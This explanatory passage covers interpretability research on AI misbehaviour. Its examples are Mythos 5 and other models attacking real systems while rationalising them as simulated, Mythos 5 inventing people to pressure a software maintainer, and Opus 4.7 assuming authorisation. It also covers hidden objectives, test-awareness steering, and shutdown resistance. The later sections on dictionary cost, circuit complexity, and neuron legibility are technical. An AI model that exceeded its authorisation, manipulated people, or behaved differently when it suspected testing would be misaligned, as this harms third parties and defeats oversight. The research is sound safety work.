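The behavioural tests don't settle whether Mythos 5 reached its view of the internet through biased reasoning and then held it sincerely, or kept some representation of the truth while writing something else. Either could produce the same actions and evasive answers. Any difference between them should be easier to find in the activations.

The researchers looked for it with natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into short descriptions, and with a newer tool, the template lens. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word in a large collection of text. If the model writes "this is a simulation" while its activations resemble those that usually precede "probably", it may be less certain than it sounds.

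Representations of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" were elevated at 11.6 per cent of token positions in sentences that described the environment as simulated, compared with 8.2 per cent in a matched control. The sentences describing the environment as simulated contained no such words. This small difference may reflect the kind of sentence more than any doubt about the claim it makes. People often write "probably" when they infer something about their surroundings, so a model could represent the word as a natural continuation even if it is confident.

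The model's reasoning explicitly called the environment simulated in 234 actions. For 44 of these (19 per cent), the autoencoders produced a description indicating that the environment was real, although the surrounding text did not raise that possibility. In one case, the model wrote about the "simulated internet" while the description stated that the network was real.

To interpret the 19 per cent, we would need to know how often the autoencoder describes a system as real when that is irrelevant to what the model is doing. Its descriptions often contain invented details, and it could easily add "real" to a description of a web page. The part of the autoencoder that writes the descriptions also starts as a copy of the model being studied. Copies of Mythos 5 classified most of these tool outputs as real when shown them on their own, so the autoencoder could be adding that judgement itself,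 even if the model was not representing the systems as real at the time.

The researchers also applied the autoencoders to 2,430 answers in which the model called its actions harmless and its environment simulated. In 103 of them, or 4 per cent, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned rationalisation, for instance that the model was "building a justification for continuing". An answer counted only if it had at least ten tokens for which at least three of five descriptions mentioned rationalisation, which guards against a single invented phrase. Anthropic cautions that the descriptions might still just summarise the text, because the model was in fact writing an argument that its environment was simulated and would probably have gone on with the task.

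Anthropic says these findings are inconclusive on their own and only weakly suggest that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. It found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest. The activation readings therefore suggest that the model may have had doubts it did not state, but the case against the July explanation rests mainly on the isolated tool outputs and the edited transcripts. That case would be almost as strong if the readings had shown nothing.

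An experiment that changed the supposed doubt could have made the internal evidence stronger. If strengthening the representation that the network is real stopped the attacks, as the explicit line did, that would show that the representation can influence the decision.

### Other models, other explanations

An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, broke into third-party systems after its own target had shut down. It used roughly 50,000 tokens to test whether the internet it could reach was real, and concluded that this internet was a complete replica. Later it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped attacking it.

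When Anthropic reran the model from the point where it had stopped in this transcript, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of runs. Anyone who read only the transcript might instead conclude that the model was careful and had made an honest mistake. If every further ten actions gave it an independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping, it would stop within 100 actions about 43 per cent of the time. But if the same reasoning carried over from one decision to the next, it might never stop. The researchers don't know which is closer to the truth.

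The recognition did affect whether the model stopped. When the researchers replaced the real company's name with an invented one, or made other details look fake, the model never stopped. When they began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, it stopped in every run. It stopped in 14 per cent of runs after a neutral opening, and in none after an opening that said the internet was simulated. So this model's written conclusion about whether the situation was real strongly affected its actions, at least when the researchers wrote that conclusion themselves.

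Its conclusion was still biased. Separate copies of the model judged 66 per cent of the evidence it had gathered to be signs of the real internet, while the model itself had read 31 per cent that way. When asked afterwards, it conceded the bias at least partly every time. An agent with no acceptable way to stop has more reason to believe whatever lets it continue. In reruns where the instructions let the model give up without penalty, it always abandoned the task within four turns of losing its target.

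The internal readings added little here. The autoencoders showed a consistent sign of rationalisation at one point in the transcript, after the model had worked out that its internet access was real and was looking for reasons to continue. Elsewhere in its reasoning, they showed no hidden belief that the environment was real.

In answer to a hypothetical question, the model said 225 times out of 300 that it would not proceed if it knew its target was real, then carried on with the task in 210 of those 225 answers. The autoencoders also gave a stable sign of rationalisation in 10 of the 210. As a check, Anthropic looked at answers in which the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped, and found no reliable sign of it. This is the right comparison, but it needs many answers to be informative. If it covered only the other 15 of those 225 answers, and the true rate were the same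 10 in 210, the chance of finding no sign would be 48 per cent.

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake when it attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. It wrote openly that the company's website was real, but it seems to have assumed that the company was taking part in the exercise. In answers to follow-up questions, it called the company real 89 per cent of the time and described itself as authorised to access the system 75 per cent of the time.

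Anthropic tested this explanation with different additions to the transcript:

| Addition | Reruns in which Opus 4.7 acted against the real system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing an established business | 67% |
| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

After the notice, most of the remaining actions only read information. Evidence that the system was real made no difference because the model already accepted it, while evidence about permission changed its behaviour a great deal. The same kind of experiment, using only text, therefore separated two explanations that a list of harmful actions would not distinguish. It also showed that the model had neglected to ask whether it had permission. In reruns of the key moments, Opus 4.7 asked this only 1.5 per cent of the time.

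### The British institute's experiments

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in July 2026. Its *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5, in 10 of 122 test runs. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The maintainer rejected the code. UK AISI wrote at the time that the evidence was mixed on whether the agent thought it was in a fictional test.

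Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published in October alongside the institute's own investigation, reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs. In the institute's investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) approached the disputed question differently from the September assessment. They edited the summary that the harness makes when a transcript gets too long, then let the model continue from it in a simulated environment. Separately, they asked the model about the maintainer and the scope of its task.

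The edits added evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. After about four edits, Mythos 5 more often than not said, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even after 16 edits, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. In one of those, its reasoning dwelt on the contradictions in the summary.

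Other models showed the same gap. Six of the seven tested often attacked in conditions where they said, when asked, that an attack would cause real harm. The size of the gap depends somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the evidence of a gap was clear for just three models.

Mythos 5 also gave worse reasons than the others. Järviniemi and colleagues counted how often each model, when asked whether the maintainer was real, used any of 15 kinds of argument they considered clearly invalid. One was that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding tools, though many human programmers have such files too. All the invalid arguments they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Ordinary incompetence should produce some errors in the other direction too, and it doesn't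 explain why Mythos 5 used invalid arguments more often than less capable models from the same company. The researchers take this as evidence of motivated reasoning, probably aimed at finishing the task.

The behavioural evidence is substantial, but it goes no further than this. The institute's researchers acknowledge that they relied heavily on chains of thought and answers from the models they were studying, with no clear way to verify them. This problem affects their main result less than their explanation of it, because the edited summaries and the continued attacks don't depend on the model's honesty.

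Their experiments do not show whether the knowledge Mythos 5 expressed when asked was active while it was attacking. The question itself may have prompted the model to work out the answer, much as a question about line length made numbers appear in the Jacobian lens. Researchers with white-box access could usefully compare the same representation during an attack and during an answer, especially if they then strengthened it during the attack.

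### When a model suspects a test

Newer models did better in these scenarios. Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking tasks and measured how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task. Mythos 5 did so in 60 per cent of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 1 per cent and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 per cent. But the newer Claude models were much more likely to suspect the task was a test of their alignment. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2 per cent of runs, although when asked about the task's purpose, it identified it as an alignment test in 45 per cent of answers.

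The improvement could therefore come from better training or from better recognition of tests. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute it to better alignment. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute and Anthropic disagree about which explanation is right.

Suspicion can also have the opposite effect, because a model that correctly thinks its victims are simulated may behave worse than it would towards real people. In Anthropic's simulated version of the hacking task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of 150 runs, compared with 31 per cent for Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had described at least part of the situation as fake. In the institute's evaluation, GPT-6 Astra said in 89 per cent of its runs that its tool results were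 fabricated, which makes its 32 per cent rate of attempted attacks difficult to interpret.

Investigators who study only a model's behaviour have some trouble isolating the effect of its suspicion that it is being tested. Making the scenario more realistic changes the scenario as well as the suspicion, and a model that doesn't mention a test may still suspect one. If investigators have access to the activations, they can suppress the suspicion directly without changing the prompt.

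Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic researchers found the model's internal representations related to fake or suspicious scenarios and suppressed them by steering. According to the system card (the company's report on its testing), the model then misbehaved more often in some tests. Its good behaviour had therefore depended partly on those representations, and researchers could not have established this by counting how often it mentioned being tested. Steering may also disturb other things, such as the model's general wariness, so the result is only as convincing as the comparison with steering in unrelated directions. Still, this is the only case here where changing the network's internal state answered a question that changing the prompt could not answer cleanly.

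The same experiment on Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 would provide direct evidence in the dispute about their improvement. If they still refused with their suspicion suppressed, better training would be the more likely explanation. If the attacks returned, the low rates in the institute's evaluation would be weak evidence of how these models behave when they think nobody is testing them.

### A hidden objective

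In the incidents, nobody knew the correct explanation in advance. In an auditing game, the organizers do know it, because they give a model a hidden objective and ask investigators to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran one in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), using the model that had learned to exploit biases in the systems that score a language model's answers. Four teams investigated the model, knowing only that something might be wrong with it.

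Three teams had the model's weights and its training data, and they found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it failed. The successful teams combined sparse autoencoders with behavioural experiments and searches of the training data for suspicious documents. Those searches require no knowledge of what a network computes, so the comparison doesn't show how much looking inside helped. A fair test of looking inside would give two groups the same data and only one of them the activations.

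The model had learned to conceal its objective when writing as the assistant. Later in the study, researchers who already knew the objective had the model write the user's side of a conversation instead, and it sometimes gave the objective away. So the fourth team's failure does not prove that the objective was undetectable from the model's behaviour. With sparse autoencoders, though, investigators may not need to think of such a trick, because they can find a clue, such as a feature for biases in scoring systems, without already suspecting what it means.

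An auditor who discovers a hidden concept has a better idea of what to test, but still has to test it. Tools that find such concepts have failed to improve predictions about edited prompts, which suggests that finding a concept is not enough.

### Resistance to being shut down

Some of the most alarming explanations of an agent's behaviour can be checked with very few tools. In 2025 the research group Palisade reported that several models had interfered with a shutdown script while working on a series of maths problems. One possible explanation was that the models wanted to keep running. Another was that they had been told to finish the problems and treated the shutdown as an obstacle.

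In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind examined why Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted being shut down. They read the model's chain of thought and found that it was mostly about completing the assigned problems. To test whether this explained the resistance, they changed the prompt to state clearly that allowing the shutdown took priority over the problems, and the resistance disappeared.

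A drive for self-preservation should have persisted at least some of the time after that clarification, while confusion about priorities should have disappeared. The researchers took a hypothesis from the chain of thought and tested it with the new prompt, so their explanation did not depend on trusting what the model said. They did not use activation readings. Those would have been more useful if Gemini had kept resisting after the instructions were clear, because reading its reasoning would then have left the researchers in roughly the same position as Anthropic with Mythos 5 in July 2026.

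## What limits tracing in the largest models?

According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), researchers studying Gemini 2.5 Pro's resistance to shutdown did not read its activations, partly because white-box methods take a lot of resources to apply to such a large model. They tried simpler methods first, and these were enough.

### Storage and training

Recording one long run of an agent takes a lot of space but is feasible. Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, has 64 layers, and its residual stream holds 5,120 numbers at each token. At two bytes per number, a run of 100,000 tokens produces

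64 layers × 100,000 tokens × 5,120 numbers × 2 bytes ≈ 65.5 gigabytes

The transcript takes up less than a megabyte. Saving the activations of each layer's 25,600 feed-forward units would add another 328 gigabytes.

An investigator can avoid most of this storage by saving only the transcript. The weights are fixed, so running the same tokens through the network again reproduces the activations, apart from small rounding differences. Rerunning the tokens takes computing time, and it works only if the transcript is complete.

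Training a feature dictionary takes far more resources, because the dictionary learns from activations on a huge amount of text. Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind released in December 2025 for its open Gemma 3 models, is one of the largest public collections of such dictionaries. According to the company's announcement, producing it involved storing about 110 petabytes of data, enough to hold 1.7 million runs like the one above. It also involved training more than a trillion parameters, while the largest Gemma 3 model has only 27 billion.

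Dictionaries get so large because every feature needs one vector to read it from the activation and another to write it back. With a million features, a dictionary for one layer of Qwen3-32B would have 2 × 1,000,000 × 5,120 parameters, or about 10 billion. Dictionaries for all 64 layers would have 655 billion, twenty times as many as the model. A linear probe at one layer has 5,121. In a companion post on useful directions for research, Google DeepMind notes that such probes need little extra compute because they largely reuse computation the model already does. Compute is therefore a much bigger problem for describing everything in a network than for monitoring one property.

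### What do the dictionaries miss?

Even a dictionary that takes a lot of computing power to train does not fully reproduce the activations. Researchers measure the effect of this error by replacing the activations at one layer with the dictionary's reconstruction and letting the model continue from there. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that, with the best sparse autoencoders of the time, the altered model usually predicted text only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the original's computing power.

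Researchers usually report the increase in loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, and this can make the damage look small. Loss falls more and more slowly as training compute C grows. Suppose the part of it that more training could remove is proportional to C^−0.15, and that a dictionary raises this part from 0.5 to 0.7. The altered model is then as good as one trained with

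(0.5 / 0.7)^(1/0.15) ≈ 0.11

of the compute. An increase of just 0.2 in the loss would have cancelled the benefit of 89 per cent of the training. These numbers are only illustrative, and Neel Nanda replied to Bushnaq that finding the right curve for a real model is hard. Bushnaq's estimate is also for one dictionary at one layer. Tracing a circuit through several layers takes several dictionaries, which could degrade the model further.

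Dictionaries have improved since 2024, but Google DeepMind wrote at the end of 2025 that their error was still significant and showed no signs of going away. Larger autoencoders pick up concepts that smaller ones leave in the error, so the error contains real information. The team suspects that networks have some legible structure, which explains the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. Interpretability research has made little progress on these rules. An average over ordinary text doesn't show whether they matter at the token where an agent picks a tool.

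### Labour

Labelling one attribution graph by hand took a researcher one to two hours, and GPT-5 mini did it for 5 to 60 cents in the experiments by Patel, Zhang and Hu. But each graph explains only one token. In the study of the gap between belief and action in gpt-oss-20b, the model wrote a median of 1,480 tokens of reasoning before each decision. At the same rates, labelling a graph for each of those tokens would take 1,480 to 2,960 hours by hand or cost $74 to $888 with GPT-5 mini.

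Tracing only the few tokens that matter would be better, but how to find them without losing important information is an open research problem, according to Google DeepMind.

AI agents can also run some of the experiments. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had agents investigate individual neurons (feed-forward units) in the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and write a short description of each. A person doing this by hand for the roughly 1.6 million neurons in another model, Qwen3-32B, would need nearly 14 years of full-time work, even at one minute per neuron.

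Another model, given the descriptions, predicted with 95 per cent accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage. That task is fairly easy, because the passages that activate the neuron were compared with random text. If a neuron responds to Colorado, for example, few random passages will resemble the ones that activate it. In a harder test, the model had to simulate the neuron's activation token by token in text where the neuron was strongly active. Putting the simulated values into the network repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. Automation has evidently made labels much cheaper to produce, but a label that is good on average can still be wrong about the decision being traced.

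### How hard is it to find a circuit?

Even if the labels are cheap, a computer may also need too long to search for the right circuit. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves that many versions of this search are intractable even for simple feed-forward networks. One version asks for the smallest set of units that gives the same output as the whole network on a particular input.

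These proofs show that a fast method for finding circuits would also solve other problems that most computer scientists believe have no fast solution. Each therefore rests on an assumption:

| What the result rules out | Assumption | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A method whose running time grows only as a polynomial in the size of the network | P ≠ NP | Open |
| A method that is slow only when some chosen feature of the model or circuit, such as the circuit's size, is large | FPT ≠ W[1] | Open |
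| A fast method that is guaranteed to come close to the best answer | P ≠ NP, plus an assumption that randomness does not help, for methods that use it | Open |

OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026, but P versus NP remains open, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science*. The hypothesis said that solving the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. It is not one of the assumptions in the table, but it would have implied the second one, FPT ≠ W[1]. That assumption has therefore lost some support, though it could still be true.

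The refutation doesn't make searching for the smallest circuit practical either. An algorithm can run faster than exponential time and still need, say, 2^(n / log₂ n) steps for n components. For a million components, that is about 2^50,000 steps.

Such a proof shows only that no fast method would work on every network, and trained networks may be easier. Researchers also rarely need the smallest circuit. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) distinguishes four standards, using a toy network with two input bits, x₁ and x₂. Its six components compute x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁⊕x₂, x₁⊕x₂ and 0, where ⊕ stands for XOR. The network combines all six with XOR, and everything cancels except x₂.

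| Standard | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of the components breaks the circuit | Components 1 to 5 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | Components 1, 2 and 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | Components 2 and 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer components | Component 1 |

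Adolfi and colleagues showed how to find a quasi-minimal circuit among n components in only about log₂ n tests. Their method orders the components and searches for a point where removing one more breaks the circuit, halving the range with each test. For the 1.6 million neurons of Qwen3-32B, this takes about 21 tests. Hadad and colleagues' method for finding locally minimal circuits can take on the order of n² tests, or 2.7 trillion for the same neurons. At one test per second, the first search would take 21 seconds and the second could take 85,000 years. However, the faster search gives a weak guarantee, since a quasi-minimal circuit can include almost the whole network, as it does in the toy example.

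Proving that a circuit behaves like the full network can be slow. Researchers normally check a circuit on a sample of inputs, but Hadad and colleagues found that even tiny changes to those inputs could make such circuits disagree with the network. They used verification software to find circuits whose output provably stays within a set distance of the network's for every input in a small continuous region. Their experiments used standard vision models from verification research, which are far smaller than the language models behind today's agents.

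### Closed models

Outside researchers cannot use any of these methods on a model whose weights a company keeps secret. After the Gemini investigation, the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even when the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority, so the explanation for Gemini's behaviour may not apply to them. Google DeepMind's researchers suggested that models specialised for coding might be drawn to anything that looks like a coding puzzle, including a shutdown script, but they could not investigate because the models are closed.

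Access also affects how far others can check a finding. Anthropic was studying its own models when it found evidence that Haiku plans rhymes and when it interpreted Mythos 5's activations. Researchers elsewhere can repeat the methods on open models, but when the results differ, as they did for rhymes, they can't tell whether the method or the model caused the difference.

The disadvantage is likely to grow if models write down less of their reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without reasoning in its chain of thought. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

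### Are large networks tangled?

Much of the expense of tracing comes from the belief that neurons can't be studied directly because each one responds to several unrelated things, which researchers need a dictionary to separate. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argued that this belief was mistaken. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped produce some of the original evidence for it.

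That evidence came partly from InceptionV1, an image classifier. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. In another example, a feature for cars seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons, which researchers took to be superposition. Cammarata now says that nothing later in the network uses that combination. He also retrained the classifier on the same data with ordinary architectural improvements, and found 99 to 100 per cent of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than mixing unrelated things.

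Language models looked worse. In 2023, Anthropic researchers scored neurons in a small one-layer model for interpretability, and the median neuron got 0 out of 14. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. His new estimates for Qwen3-32B are very different:

| Share of neuron poles | Cammarata's judgement |
|---|---|
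| About 90% | One main job, often with small related offshoots |
| About 7% | Two related jobs |
| About 2–4% | Not yet understood |

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. In most current language models, a neuron computes

a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

and adds a × w to the residual stream. Here x is the layer's input, while g, u and w are vectors fixed by training. SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU that is close to zero for very negative inputs. A positive a adds w to the stream and a negative a subtracts it, so the two signs can have different jobs.

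The estimates are preliminary, and Cammarata says they depend on how weak an activation must be before it is ignored and on what counts as one thing. He explains most apparent mixtures as growth from one use to a related one. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". This history is plausible, but a definition of "related" loose enough to link cats to cars in two steps could make almost any mixture look orderly.

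Evidence about what neurons add to the stream is less open to this objection. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active on prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on prompts about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron adds "John" in both cases, though the prompts seem unrelated. In the sampled cases, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. Changing a fact usually required changing many neurons, though most of them represented something related to the fact.

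In Goodfire's technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges and colleagues tested how many neurons a model needs at a time. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many groups of neurons. When they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen groups at each layer and set the rest to zero, the loss rose by 2.9 per cent. They call this effect modest, but Bushnaq's point about loss applies here too. If the total loss were 2.0, it would rise by 0.058, and on the illustrative curve above the model would do only as well as one trained with about half the compute.

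inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the test on 23 open models with the same limit on the rise in loss. In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the number needed per token increased about twentyfold, because the largest model has so many more. Even the favourable result for Qwen leaves a lot to read. In a model with 40 layers, 320 neurons per layer would be 12,800 per token, compared with an average of 235 features per token in the transcoder for Haiku. Neurons can therefore be individually clear and still be too numerous for anyone to follow a decision through them.

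Another critic asks whether the results would hold for unusual text. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) proposes trying jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, since interpretability is supposed to help with behaviour that nobody anticipated. The post also suggests checking whether an explanation predicts behaviour better than reading the prompt does. Sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders failed a similar check in Karvonen and colleagues' experiments, and descriptions of neurons have not yet been tested this way.

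The two sides may partly be describing different parts of the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, because superposition everywhere would create too much interference and the stream needs compression more. The dimensions of Qwen3-32B support part of this. Its 1.6 million neurons all write to a stream with 5,120 dimensions, about 320 neurons per dimension, so their directions have to overlap. This does not show how many distinct concepts the stream holds, but it does mean that neurons without superposition would not be enough to make the stream, which attention heads read from, easy to interpret.

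Neurons do reasonably well on practical tasks for something that needs no training. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models with extra training. These results support using neurons as a first tool, even if the stronger claim that 90 per cent of poles have one main function is wrong.

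### Why two laboratories changed course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had given up on near-complete reverse-engineering of networks. It now picks practical safety problems and measures progress on test tasks, such as finding a change to a prompt that stops an unwanted behaviour. Its researchers start with the simplest methods, including reading the chain of thought, and try complicated ones only if those fail.

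Disappointing results from sparse autoencoders were a large part of the reason. The Google DeepMind team had spent much of 2024 on them and had measured progress mainly by how accurately they rebuilt activations with few features. The team now considers relying on that measure a mistake, because nobody knew how much error was acceptable or what a lower error would make possible. Tests on real tasks were more informative. The team had predicted that classifiers built on autoencoder features would handle unfamiliar data better than ordinary probes, but this was mostly false. The autoencoders also performed poorly at removing knowledge from models.

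In the team's main example, Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, which raised the model's measured misalignment rate from 0 to about 8 per cent. No method, including sparse autoencoders, did this better than a steering direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts. The team still values autoencoders for finding things nobody thought to look for, such as hidden goals.

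In his account of Anthropic's priorities, published on 3 December 2026, Lindsey emphasises urgent demand more than disappointment. The company's team had long aimed to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable parts, but it has shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey wants better monitoring of activations because chains of thought may reveal less in future. He also cites the growing number of incidents to investigate, including the attacks on real systems. The team is also continuing basic research on how models think and generalise, often at a higher level than individual components.

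Both teams are betting that partial explanations will be good enough. Google DeepMind accepts that interpretability is poor at giving complete or precise explanations, so it looks for evidence of why a model did one particular thing rather than trying to prove that the model is safe in general. A partial explanation could show that the office agent ignored the file because it judged the file out of date, but it could not rule out other considerations that would make the agent ignore a file.

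### The case for full reverse-engineering

Anyone who wants that kind of assurance still has a reason to aim for a complete account. The detailed account of the Sokoban network led researchers to an unexpected prediction about how the network chooses routes and to a fix for larger boards. A probe for the next move could have predicted most of the network's play but would not have suggested either result.

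In a comment on Google DeepMind's post, one researcher objected that scientists can rarely say in advance how an important breakthrough will be useful, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to justify their work by its effects within ten years. Others replied that most progress comes from small improvements. The DeepMind team partly agrees with the researcher and wants some of the field to continue with basic science, but thinks too many researchers already prefer it.

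Practical tasks can also mislead researchers. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a test and still miss every strategic lie. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* warns that a model that translates activations into text can invent the thoughts it is supposed to reveal, and argues that researchers should commit either to understanding the network or to improving the score. Researchers don't always have to choose, because predicting the result of a new intervention is both a practical task and a test of understanding. DeepMind proposes such predictions and says it would judge full reverse-engineering by the same standard.

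If Cammarata is right, the full approach could take much less computation, since researchers could study a network's own neurons without first training a dictionary larger than the network. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI has discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's research. But even if the neurons were legible, researchers would still have to work out how thousands of them interact at each token, over all the tokens that lead to an agent's decision.
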